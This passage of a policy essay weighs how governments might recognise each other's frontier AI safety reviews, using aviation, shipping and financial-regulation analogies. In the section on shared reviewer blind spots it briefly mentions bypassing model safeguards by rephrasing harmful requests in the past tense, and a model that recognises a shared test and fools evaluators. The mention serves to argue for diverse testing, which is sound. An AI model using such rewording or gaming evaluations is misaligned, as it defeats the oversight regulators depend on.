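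The doubling rate describes the best models available at each date. A single model with fixed weights, tools and computing limits does not improve tenfold in a year. The rate therefore matters most when recognition covers something broader than one model, such as a developer's whole product line or an institute's testing methods. If Canada checks the London institute's competence in testing once a year, the institute may be applying the same methods to models with ten times the horizon by the next check. METR itself had this problem in May 2026, when it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

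### Expiry, triggers, notice and suspension

An agreement can keep recognition current in several ways, which differ in who has to act and how much that person needs to know.

| Tool | Who acts | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The developer or home regulator applies for renewal | None; the date is enough | On a date everyone knows in advance |
| Re-evaluation at a defined capability | The developer reports the result, and an institute repeats the test | A test result above an agreed mark | Weeks |
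| Notice of major changes | The developer | Its own record of changes | Before the change reaches users |
| Safeguard clause | The host regulator | Reasonable suspicion of danger | Days |
| Automatic suspension | Nobody needs to decide | A breach that is easy to verify | At once |

The main benefit of an expiry date is that Canadian officials don't have to show that a British finding has become unreliable, because someone else has to show that it still holds. If Canada will tolerate growth by a factor of F before reviewing a finding, recognition should last about 3.6 × log₂F months, which is 3.6 months for a doubling, just under six months for a tripling and a year for a tenfold rise. The formula suits product lines and testing methods. Nobody has a comparable growth rate for a model that stays the same while its users find better tools, so a year for such models is a guess, though probably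 a reasonable one.

Short expiry dates create a lot of work for institutes. If ten developers each needed a new evaluation every 3.6 months, institutes would have to run about 33 a year. The London institute, one of the best funded, assessed 30 models in total between 2023 and 2025. METR says one time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and those tests cover only a few kinds of work. An overloaded institute would be tempted to renew old findings without much checking, which is worse than letting them lapse, because host regulators would think the findings had been properly checked.

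Re-evaluating a model when it reaches a defined capability focuses effort where it is more likely to matter. Canada and Britain might agree that a finding lapses once a model can break into a standard practice network without human help. The developer would test for this regularly, using the best tools its customers have, and the London institute would repeat the test whenever the developer reported that the model had passed. Someone also has to keep the test hard enough to measure the capability that triggers re-evaluation. A trigger set at a time horizon of 40 hours would have been useless in May, when METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

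Notice of major changes is the least burdensome measure, but how well it works depends on how an agreement defines "major". Judging by the MAX, the definition should list facts and leave out judgements such as "new or novel". A developer might have to send notice whenever it changed the weights, let the model use a new kind of tool, removed a safeguard or raised the limit on computation per task. Most notices would need no response. They would give the host a record of how much the model had changed from the version it had on file, and the host could ask for tests when the combined changes became large enough.

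A safeguard clause lets a host regulator suspend recognition when it sees a danger. EASA used this kind of power when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days after the Ethiopian crash, without American consent and before anyone had proved the cause. A directive of 12 March 2019 applied the grounding to foreign airlines. EASA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021) replaced that directive and set the terms on which those airlines could resume flying the MAX into, within and out of the EU. An AI agreement should likewise let a host act on suspicion. It could also require the host to publish its reasons within a few days and review the suspension every month, so that governments don't use the clause to protect their own companies.

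The host would also need to decide which uses of the model a suspension stops, and how soon. Canada could perhaps stop the model immediately from acting as an agent on government networks, but let a hospital keep using it for another month to summarise records.

Automatic suspension is useful when the host might hesitate because its economy depends on the model, as the European Commission seems to have done over Privacy Shield. The trigger should be a fact that nobody can reasonably dispute, such as a missed renewal, an unreported change to the model's weights or a refusal to give the host's chosen testers access. Under that last condition, Canada would have stopped relying on British findings for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, when Anthropic launched the model without giving Britain access. A test score would be a poor trigger, because different prompts can change it by nine points.

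Canada would probably need most of these tools together. The MAX's approval had no expiry date or capability trigger, the notices were scattered across too many documents, and the foreign authorities did not use their emergency powers until after the second crash, 132 days after the first.

### Could foreign regulators use Amodei's waiting period?

All these tools work better with a pause in which to use them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He set out five elements for an American law, including mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that period, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future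 frontier models.

The main criticism is that the wait is too short to slow AI down much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model and finds that the wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both results come from versions of the same group's model, so they are not really independent.

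The total delay matters less to foreign regulators than the testing time. If British testers had to wait for the Americans to finish 30 days of testing and then needed three weeks of their own, they would finish on day 51. Governments would then have nine days left to discuss the results in a 60-day wait, or 39 days in a 90-day wait. If both teams started on day 1, they would both finish by day 30, leaving governments 30 days of the 60-day wait, three weeks more than if the British had started second.

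Anthropic's own version gives them far less than this. As an experiment, the company has promised not to use any new frontier-advancing model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. If the Americans went first, Anthropic could use the model in its research for more than two weeks before the British saw it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude will be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

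Even a 90-day wait leaves a large gap for a host, because it restricts the use of a model for research on future models but does not by itself delay sales. The hospital in Toronto could be using the model on day 2, while the company's own researchers still had to wait. Amodei separately wants governments to have the power to block releases, but a foreign regulator would still need notice that training had finished, access to the model, and some say in what happened next. An agreement could require the American agency to answer a partner's written concerns before ending the wait.

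The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" raises the same problem as the Changed Product Rule, because a company could produce a series of modestly improved models, none significantly more capable than the one before. Lifland's estimate generously assumes the wait applies to every increment. If it did, a developer that finished an improved model every six weeks would always have at least one under review and sometimes two, and testers might never catch up.

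Foreign regulators also need evidence that they can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an unusually close study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the report, Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing such details could defeat the purpose of a slowdown. But a regulator in Ottawa with 90 days and only the published report could not verify its conclusions. Giving partner governments confidential access to the evidence would make the wait far more useful to them than adding another month.

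No such law is close to passing. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, and that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, are more interested in passing it but may face White House resistance.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Amodei had acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation had attracted this accusation before.

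Anthropic has a conflict of interest. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Mandatory evaluations and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for any developer, so they burden small developers more. A slower race could also help the leader stay ahead.

But parts of the plan would be strange choices for a company seeking protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. An incumbent seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. The waiting period would also hurt the leader most, because a rival two months behind could use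 the time to catch up.

Sacks's charge is therefore a weak explanation of the whole plan, but he does identify a real danger in how the plan might work. The company would know more than anyone about whether a new model was "significantly" better, and could influence what evaluators were allowed to publish. A host regulator can't judge Amodei's motives and doesn't need to. It can refuse to count an American waiting period as a safety review unless someone other than the developer decides which models must wait, and the regulator's own testers, or testers it trusts, can see the evidence.

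## Whether recognition rewards the weakest rules

A mutual recognition agreement takes away much of a host regulator's freedom to reject foreign reviews it distrusts. If ten governments accept one another's reviews, a developer needs only one of them to approve its model and can choose the least demanding. The other nine still have stricter laws, but the developer no longer has to satisfy them. Governments that want its business then have a reason to relax their own reviews. Germany raised much the same concern about low-alcohol liqueur in 1979.

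Regulatory arbitrage is possible without mutual recognition, but developers gain less from it. A company that moves to a country with lax rules must still meet EU rules to sell in Europe. If the EU recognized that country's rules, the country's approval would be enough.

EU law already has a small version of the problem. The AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which a national authority supervises a company while it develops and tests an AI system. The Commission can issue guidelines to ensure that taking part has the same legal effect throughout the EU. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that some developers will respond by choosing the sandbox they think is least strict.

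How easily a developer can find a more lenient regulator depends on who picks its home regulator. If an agreement assigns each developer to the country where it is based, the developer has to move the company to change regulators, but if it can choose, it only has to apply elsewhere.

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that fragmented rules could cause a race to the bottom, yet it recommends mutual recognition as part of the solution. The two positions are consistent because it would limit recognition to systems that meet strong shared safety standards. Whether that is enough depends on how much reviewers differ in strictness above the shared minimum.

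### Three reviewers and one dangerous defect

Suppose a model has a dangerous defect, and three national institutes would catch it with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

| Arrangement | Chance that the defect escapes |
|---|---|
| All three review independently and share their findings | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| Only the best institute reviews | 0.1 |
| One review is enough, but the agreement excludes the weakest institute | 0.2 |
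| One review is enough, and the developer picks the weakest institute | 0.5 |

Letting the developer choose which institute reviews its model makes an escape 50 times as likely as it would be with three independent reviews. A floor that excludes the weakest institute reduces the risk from 0.5 to 0.2, which is still 20 times the risk with all three. Adding the weakest institute as an extra reviewer halves the chance of an escape, but relying on it alone is dangerous.

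The figure of 0.01 depends on the institutes sharing their findings and acting on them. If they don't, the country with the weakest institute will admit the model half the time, even when another institute has found the defect. The figure also assumes that the institutes keep working as hard as before. If each one relaxed because two others were checking, and their chances of catching the defect fell to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the probability that all three would miss it would be 0.084.

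The figure of 0.5 is a worst case, because it assumes the developer always picks the weakest institute. If the developer chose at random, the defect would get through about 27% of the time. Many developers would also rather find a defect before their customers do. But a company in a hurry may choose the fastest review without meaning to avoid scrutiny, and that review may be fast because it checks less.

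### When the reviewers share a blind spot

Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if the institutes' mistakes are independent. Institutes that use the same prompts, tools and grading methods will tend to miss the same things.

Bengio and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. Researchers have bypassed models' safeguards by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. If three institutes all used the same list of present-tense requests, they would all miss this weakness. A model that had learned to recognise the shared test could also fool all three. Using different AI models to grade the answers may not help much, since separately developed models can have the same vulnerabilities.

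The effect on the calculation is large. Suppose the shared methods cannot detect 5% of dangerous defects, and the institutes' mistakes on the rest are independent. Each institute's overall success rate is the same as before.

| Reviewers | Defect escapes, independent mistakes | Defect escapes, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Best institute only | 10% | 10% |
| Best and second best | 2% | 5.8% |
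| All three | 1% | 5.4% |

The blind spot makes a defect more than five times as likely to get past all three institutes. In the extreme case, the weaker institutes would miss everything the best one missed, and the chance of a defect escaping would stay at 10% however many of them took part. That is still far below 50%, so shared methods weaken the case for repeating reviews but don't make it safe to let developers choose the weakest institute.

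Governments need common testing methods to compare results, but they also need different methods to catch one another's mistakes. They could agree on a set of tests that every institute runs, and each institute could add secret tests of its own.

### How large markets can raise standards

The political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" to describe how standards can rise under competition. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them so they could sell cars there. Other states later adopted California's limits.

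The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect" in 2012. AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026) summarises it as foreign companies and governments voluntarily adopting EU standards because the EU market is large and attractive. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Bradford has shown the effect in competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety, data protection and online hate speech. AI World also describes a 2022 paper in which Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish between companies selling their EU-compliant product everywhere and governments copying EU law. They thought the AI Act would probably lead to both.

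A company has to decide whether to make two versions of a product. If following the EU rule in other markets would cost $3 million and maintaining a separate version for those markets would cost $10 million, the company will follow the EU rule everywhere. If the costs are reversed, it will probably make a version for the EU only.

Recognition can remove the pressure on companies to follow a large market's strict rules. Companies follow a strict EU rule because they can't sell in Europe otherwise. If the EU accepted approval from a country with weaker rules, companies could get that approval and sell in Europe without following the EU rule. A large market therefore raises standards elsewhere only if it keeps its own requirement or limits recognition to countries with rules about as strict.

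### What AI developers did in 2025 and 2026

Watermarking is the clearest case of a developer applying a strict rule everywhere. The AI Act requires AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that new Claude models put an invisible watermark in their text wherever the company offers them, including outside Europe. Anthropic builds the mark into the model, so a single version is probably simplest. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Google and Meta also promised to adopt watermarking tools.

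Watermarks don't make a model less dangerous, but some safety rules could spread in the same way. If a test that the EU requires reveals a flaw, users everywhere get a safer model if the developer retrains it, but not if the developer only adds a filter for European customers.

Broader evidence for a Brussels effect in AI is weaker than headlines suggest. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports Thomson Reuters Foundation data on 2,973 companies. Only 13% have a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those cite the AI Act in their disclosures, and 47% of the companies that cite it have their headquarters outside the EU. That leaves about 100 non-EU companies, or 3% of the total. Many of them may just be obeying the law, since the Act also applies to foreign companies whose AI is used in the EU. Citing the Act is also much easier than changing a product to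 comply with it.

Some companies have kept EU rules inside Europe. After the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, some American firms changed only the services they offered there, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

Developers have also delayed releases. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to when they released them in the United States. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

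How regulators apply a law may matter as much as what it requires. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that Meta withheld from the EU an AI model that handles images as well as text, but planned to release it in the UK, which has similar data protection law. The company blamed unpredictable regulation. GovAI likewise points to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applied to AI.

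There is little sign that frontier developers are moving to escape safety rules. In September 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* described a dispute over the company's restructuring, which raised questions of charity law. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave (Loizos, 2025, *OpenAI denies that it’s weighing a ‘last-ditch’ California exit amid regulatory pressure*).

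Palantir, a data-analysis software company rather than a frontier developer, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026. Rutledge (2026), in *Colorado Regulatory Climate Draws Scrutiny After Palantir Relocates Headquarters to Florida*, blames Colorado's regulation, citing a passage about the state's AI law in Palantir's annual filing. But the company did not answer the Miami Herald's (2026) questions about its motives, and a union organiser interviewed by CBS News thought protests had also played a large part.

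Leaving the country would be much harder. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use existing export controls and emergency powers to stop a developer from taking its chips, money and model weights abroad. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a company could move to Europe and keep using American data centres, though the US government would then keep much of its power over the company. The difficulty of leaving offers no protection under an agreement that lets developers choose their reviewer, because a company in San Francisco could apply abroad without moving anything except perhaps a copy of its model.

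### Governments that weaken rules in advance

Competition can weaken rules even if no company moves, because legislators may loosen them to prevent a move, whether or not the threat is real. OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the wider belief that countries must give up safety rules to stay competitive, and describes the "wild west" of Chinese AI as largely a myth.

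On 6 December 2026, the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He said that Britain might lose access to the models and that no single country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, which is essentially the logic of the California effect.

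GovAI's data give Reynolds limited support. Developers did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU in the first five months of 2026, even though the EU has much more AI law than Britain. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier, and the White House's intervention over British testing in September supports this. According to Constantin, British officials fear that a new regulator could end the AI Security Institute's early access to American models. If so, Britain would be keeping its rules weak partly to satisfy the American government.

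The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. In April, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that some people attributed the delay partly to pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned that such a delay would weaken the EU's influence over other countries' rules. The postponement does not cover the duties on frontier models, but it shows that even a market as large as the EU can come under pressure to relax its rules.

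### Flags of convenience

Shipping is a long-running test of what happens when companies can choose their regulator. Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country that registers it and certifies that it meets international safety rules, and ports elsewhere generally accept the certificates. A Greek owner can register a ship in Liberia or Panama, and owners have long used such "flags of convenience" to save money and avoid stricter rules at home.

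In 1982, European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) to inspect foreign ships that call at their ports. They still accept foreign certificates as a starting point, but they can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and ban the worst offenders. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 16,474 inspections in 2025, which led to 688 detentions (4.18%), and 19 bans.

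The organisation also puts flags on a White, Grey or Black List based on three years of results. The table shows some of these flags, with detention rates calculated from the organisation's figures.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
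| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Shipowners don't always choose the weakest flags, such as Cameroon's. In European ports, the ten flags on the Black List account for only about 5% of inspections, though they account for 20% of detentions. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the most popular flags of convenience, account for about a third of inspections and are all on the White List. But the choice of flag still matters, since Panama's detention rate is more than four times Norway's.

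Port inspections probably help explain why the worst flags are unpopular. Inspectors focus on ships they consider risky, partly based on the flag's record, so a bad flag can delay an owner's ships in port. The figures can't prove this, because ships under different flags also differ in age and type. Inspections also haven't eliminated bad ships. Paris MoU's detention rate rose from 2.94% in 2020 to 4.18% in 2025, and it could not trace the rise to any one kind of fault. In the Black Sea, a separate group of authorities recorded a rate of 6.78% in 2025, its highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

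AI regulators could copy the basic arrangement. A host would accept foreign reviews but keep the right to test any model. It would publish how often it found serious problems that each home regulator had missed, and test more of the models reviewed by regulators with poor records. It could keep similar records on private evaluators, as the Paris MoU does for the companies that survey ships on behalf of flag states.

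The main difficulty is that there are far fewer frontier models than ships. Paris MoU puts a flag on its lists only after at least 30 inspections in three years, and the London institute took about three years to assess 30 models. Suppose a host re-tests ten models from each of two home regulators, and one regulator misses a serious problem in 5% of its reviews while the other does so in 20%. Even with perfect tests, the better regulator would have a clean record only 60% of the time, and the worse one 11% of the time. The host would therefore need to look at how each regulator works as well as at its results.

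Port inspection also depends on ships coming into port. The Paris MoU is increasingly worried about substandard ships that pass through its members' waters without stopping, and about false flags and forged certificates. AI agents run by companies with no local business pose the same problem.

### What coordination costs

Governments could prevent much of this by agreeing on a high minimum standard, but Bengio and colleagues write that international coordination limits national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules and can require long negotiations between countries with different priorities. They add that coordination makes rules harder to fit to each country's culture, economy and institutions.

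Countries with no frontier developer probably lose the least sovereignty. They have little control over frontier models now, and an agreement that gave them test records and a right to object would give them more. A large market such as the EU has more to lose, because it can already demand changes on its own.

Less experimentation is a more serious drawback while nobody knows which frontier rules work. If American states had agreed in 2025 to copy California, Illinois might never have required annual independent audits. An agreement should therefore set minimum results and leave governments free to try stricter or different methods. Varied methods make equivalence harder to judge, but they also keep regulators from all missing the same problems.

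Because negotiation is slow, it makes sense to start with a few countries. Mengesha considers a global system with uniform standards and binding enforcement unrealistic while governments distrust one another, and suggests beginning with bilateral agreements or groups of laboratories. Even partial coordination helps participants predict what the others will do. A small group with similar standards also has fewer members with weak rules for a developer to exploit.

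### When a second review is worth its cost

Repeating a router's interference test is usually a waste because the measurement is reliable, a second laboratory would use the same method, and a mistake would do limited damage that the seller could correct. A second review is worth more when dangers are hard to detect, the reviewers work differently, and the harm would be severe or impossible to undo, as is most clearly the case with open-weight models.

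The three-institute example allows a rough estimate of what extra reviews are worth. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a defect that would cause $1 billion in damage if the reviews missed it. If the institutes make mistakes independently, adding the second institute to the best one lowers the chance of missing the defect from 10% to 2%, which prevents an average of $4 million in damage (0.08 × 0.05 × $1 billion). Adding the weakest institute prevents another $500,000. With the shared blind spot, the two extra reviews are worth only about $2.1 million and $200,000. These numbers are invented, but they show that using the same methods can halve the value of a second review, and that a third may not be worth paying for.

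Extra reviews have other drawbacks. If each institute wrongly flags 5% of safe models, three independent reviews of a safe model will produce at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. Each extra tester also increases the risk of a leak. Sharing test records reduces the burden of duplicate reviews, because a host can spend its time on different tests.

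## How rules reach countries outside an agreement

Even a good review system can't protect people from a model that its developer never submits. Suppose Canada, Britain and the EU test every frontier model before release and accept one another's findings. A company in a country outside the agreement then trains an equally capable model and releases it untested.

People in Canada, Britain and the EU can use the model over the internet wherever its servers are. Its weights are ordinary computer files, so thieves can copy them, and anyone can if the company publishes them. A criminal can then run the model abroad and use it to attack a hospital in Toronto. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so many more groups can use a dangerous model than could have built it. An agreement that includes all but one of the countries with a frontier developer could still leave this gap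 open.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose using trade restrictions to bring the remaining countries in.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

They call their approach jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization would assess governments, and governments would go on assessing companies. It would work like this:

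1. A group of states agrees on minimum standards for frontier AI and sets up the organisation. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major players would be enough to start.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. One version would require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for companies that train with large amounts of computing, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.
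3. The organisation checks whether the state has adopted the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
4. Members ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states.
5. Members also stop exporting chips and other inputs to those states.
6. In a stricter version, a state must put these bans into its own law before it can be certified.

The stricter version addresses a common weakness of treaties. When a state breaks an agreement, each of the others would rather somebody else punished it, so often nobody does. If every member's law already contained the bans, they would apply automatically, and a government that wanted to keep trading with an uncertified state would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. But it is harder to get states to sign such an agreement, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it could collapse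 if a few large markets left.

Certification would make mutual recognition easier, because Canada would not have to judge every foreign regulator itself. Certification would also exclude the weakest reviewers, though developers could still look for the most lenient certified one.

The proposal keeps international inspectors away from the most advanced companies, because inspectors who learned how a company trains its models might pass the methods to its rivals. National regulators would inspect those companies instead. A small state without such a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but the state would impose any penalties.

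The 2023 report recommended that governments settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Three years later, no such organisation seems to exist.

### What aviation, shipping and finance have in common

The proposal copies three older systems in which an international body assesses states and others act on the result.

| System | What the international body checks | What can happen to a state that falls short |
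|---|---|---|
| Aviation: International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Whether the state supervises its airlines, airports and aircraft properly | The American FAA can bar its airlines, and China and the EU have similar policies |
| Shipping: International Maritime Organization | Whether the state applies international shipping rules | Ports can refuse or detain its ships |
| Finance: Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Whether the state has laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, and whether they work | It appears on a public list, and banks and investors become more cautious |

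Aviation comes closest to mutual recognition. Chinese law recognises a foreign pilot's licence if the issuing country applies requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. States can still act alone. Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015 after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai.

As evidence that such systems work, Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite a many thousandfold increase in passengers. They also report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because aircraft and engines also improved greatly after 1944, and a country can comply with FATF's recommendations without reducing money laundering, which is very hard to measure.

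All three systems depend on checkpoints. An aircraft has to land, a ship has to dock and a payment usually has to pass through a bank, and someone at each of these points can refuse it. A company that sells access to a model also has to pass checkpoints, because it needs customers and a way to collect their money, but a model that people download for free may not pass any.

### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

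FATF puts pressure on countries mainly by publishing their names. Its "grey list" contains jurisdictions that have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed dates and accept extra monitoring until they do (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 of them in June.

On 30 October 2026, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its increased monitoring list, known as the grey list (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). Monaco had been on the list for 28 months, since June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). FATF also put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026). A second, harsher list contains only Iran, North Korea and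 Burma. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply extra checks to dealings with Burma.

FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to countries on its grey list, but national regulators often tell firms to take the listing into account, as the Securities Commission of The Bahamas does in its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026). The EU goes further by requiring the European Commission to identify high-risk countries itself, as the Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* explains.

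Grey-listing appears to have an economic effect, but estimates of its size vary widely. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, finds that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP after a country is added to the grey list. The law firm White & Case cites another study that puts the average fall in capital inflows at 7.6% of GDP. The U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) concludes that listing has both driven successful reforms and caused economic harm.

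Governments could copy this for AI fairly cheaply by publishing a list of countries with weak frontier rules and giving each one a plan with deadlines for getting off it. The list would probably have less effect at first, because banks already check where money comes from, but few software buyers ask which country the AI in a product comes from. Governments could start by checking this when they buy AI services themselves.

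### Losing access to a market

The threat of losing customers works only if the members buy enough. Suppose the AI companies of an uncertified country earn $2 billion a year in profit abroad, and complying with the standards would cost them $500 million. If members account for 10% of that profit, staying out costs the companies $200 million, less than complying would, so they will want their government to stay out. If members account for 40%, staying out costs $800 million, and the companies have a reason to lobby for certification. A small founding group may therefore attract few newcomers until a market as large as the EU joins.

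Members can enforce a ban on uncertified AI services fairly easily by fining local companies that resell or use them. Banning goods made with uncertified AI is much harder, because nobody can tell by looking at a brake disc whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where certified companies keep records of each piece of wood and trade only with one another. Those records track physical timber, whereas an engineer can copy a design produced by a model into a new file and leave no record of where it came from. A ban would be more credible if it covered only models and the services that run them.

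Members that imposed a ban would also be giving up access to American models, which British officials already worry about losing.

### National laws that apply to foreign developers

A country can also write a law that covers foreign companies without waiting for an agreement. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of an expert meeting on how Britain might do so. The experts hoped for a "London Effect", a British version of the Brussels effect, in which developers would follow British rules voluntarily. In case some did not, the experts suggested that the law cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Britain would rely on credible foreign regulators where it could, but keep the power to act directly in an emergency.

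Britain has not passed the bill. Like Australia's planned law, such a clause would be hard to enforce against a company with no business in the country. It would therefore make the most difference for companies that do some business in Britain but do not sell their dangerous model there.

Caputo and colleagues also suggest offering free evaluations and safety certificates to developers of open-weight models, which requires no power over the developer. A company that wants businesses to trust its model might well accept, and might fix any problems the evaluation finds before publishing the weights. The offer works best on developers who are already fairly careful, because those who want to avoid scrutiny would decline.

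### The American chip rule of November 2026

Chips are easier to control than most other inputs to an AI model because only one company can use a chip at a time, while any number can use the same algorithm. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips anywhere in the world needs an American licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

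The rule sets the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, in one data centre or a linked group. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing for small projects, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly.

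The rule still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Kuala Lumpur bought chips to serve local banks and later wanted to rent them to a Chinese laboratory, it would need a licence to go above the threshold. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

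These restrictions could slow Chinese developers considerably. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) say that Moonshot, a Beijing developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

But the restrictions don't depend on how safely a company works. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives national security as the reason and mentions no safety standard. A Chinese developer would need the same licence whether it let British experts test every model or tested nothing, while a careless developer in Canada would need none. The United States added Singapore to the countries that need licences even though Singapore had run two of the international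 network's joint testing exercises.

If a restriction depended on safety, a country or company would know what it had to do to end it. Monaco got off the grey list by carrying out a plan, but a Chinese laboratory can't escape a restriction based on its parent company's nationality by improving its tests. Restricting by nationality is reasonable if the aim is to keep China behind in military and commercial AI, and slower Chinese progress may also give everyone more time to prepare for dangerous models. But this kind of restriction gives Chinese developers no reason to make their models safer.

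### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of trade restrictions

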